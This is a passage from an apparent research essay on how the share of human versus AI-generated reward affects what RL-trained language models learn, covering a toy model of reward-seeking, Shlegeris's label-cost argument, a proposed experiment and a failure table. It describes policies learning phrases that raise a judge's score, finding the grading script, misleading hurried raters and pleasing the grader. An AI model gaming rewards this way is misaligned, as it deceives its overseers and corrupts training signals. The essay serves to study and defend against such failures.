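An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, illustrates the reasoning with a toy model. Each output either reasons about the reward, which is called reward-seeking, or relies on a skill specific to the task. With 1,000 updates on a single task, the task-specific skill gets all of them. If the updates are spread evenly over 50 tasks, each task-specific skill gets only 20, but a habit of asking what the grader will reward can benefit from all 1,000, if it transfers fully between tasks. In the model's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking is at the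 start, the more varied the training has to be before it dominates.

The result depends on the assumptions that reasoning about the reward improves performance on average and transfers at least as well as the specific skills do. The essay calls some of its other assumptions unrealistic, including that the two kinds of skill develop independently. One reader objected that the model leaves out how hard a skill is to learn. The reader also pointed out that arithmetic generalizes across tasks without being reward-seeking, so varied training should favour useful general skills too.

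Neither Højmark and colleagues nor van der Weij and colleagues varied the human share. The o3 comparison shows what happened with more reinforcement learning in one run, and the newer framework concerns the variety of tasks. A smaller human share could matter indirectly, because automated rewards let a developer train longer and on many more kinds of tasks than human judging would allow. But a policy trained entirely on human judgments could also learn to reason about what the raters want.

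### Fewer labels or a different lesson

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research sees scarce human labels mainly as a matter of cost and efficiency. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), he considers models that take many actions, any of which a person could judge correctly with enough time. The goal of better oversight is then to get more accurate judgments from each hour of human work. If larger models learn more from each label, the best strategy may be to collect "many fewer and much more expensive labels" than developers did at the time.

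A simple calculation supports this. A thousand hours of work produces 30,000 two-minute labels or 500 two-hour ones. Suppose the hurried labellers share a bias of 0.05, perhaps because they fall for confident answers, and the careful ones have none. The large set then has an error of 0.05 and the small set 0.022, roughly the same comparison as between pooled AI labels and human labels alone. The human share falls 60-fold, yet the reward improves. On this view, a low human share is not a problem in itself, and developers should worry about bias in the labels, whoever made them.

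The opposing view is that model-generated rewards contain patterns that human judgments lack, and that these patterns change what the policy learns. A policy can discover which phrases raise a judge model's score or where the grading script is, and it gets better at this with more training. Careful human labels elsewhere in the data don't remove those opportunities.

Shlegeris's view fits most of the failures well, because a modest number of good human labels in the right places helps with judges' tastes, shared errors and rare harms. It fits self-labelled reward less well, because the policy changes the standard it is trained on. TraPO suggests that verified answers can help with that too. For grader-pleasing, the evidence doesn't favour either view. The two views are compatible, and Shlegeris is one of van der Weij's co-authors.

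To separate them, a developer could train several copies of one policy on the same tasks for the same number of steps. A large fixed model would stand in for people. It would supply all of the reward for one copy, a tenth for another and a hundredth for a third, and an AI judge would supply the rest. The belief test of Højmark and colleagues would show whether the copies with less human-like reward side more with the grader. Until someone runs this experiment, it remains unknown whether that failure gets better or worse as the human share shrinks.

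| Failure | As the human share falls | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's taste for length or its own style | Has more influence on the reward | Length or stock phrases increase while human scores don't | Debias, and compare which traits people and the judge favour before training |
| Judge's preference for a position | Adds noise, but no direction if the order is random | Verdicts change when the answers swap places | Judge each pair in both orders |
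| Errors that all the models share | Grow while disagreement shrinks | None within the ensemble, but people and the judge differ on random outputs | Keep random human labels, and show the judge the source |
| Rare harms | Get worse if the judge misses them, better if it recognizes them | Often none until the harm is common | Test the judge on collected examples, and have people check what it flags |
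| Self-labelled majority answers | Wrong answers reinforce themselves | Agreement rises while accuracy on labelled problems stalls or falls | Keep some verified problems, and filter the rest against them |
| Misleading human raters | Depends on how carefully people judge | Quick approval rises while careful checks show no gain | Collect fewer, slower judgments |
| Pleasing the grader | Unknown | Behaviour changes with what the model believes the grader rewards | Run belief tests on checkpoints during training |
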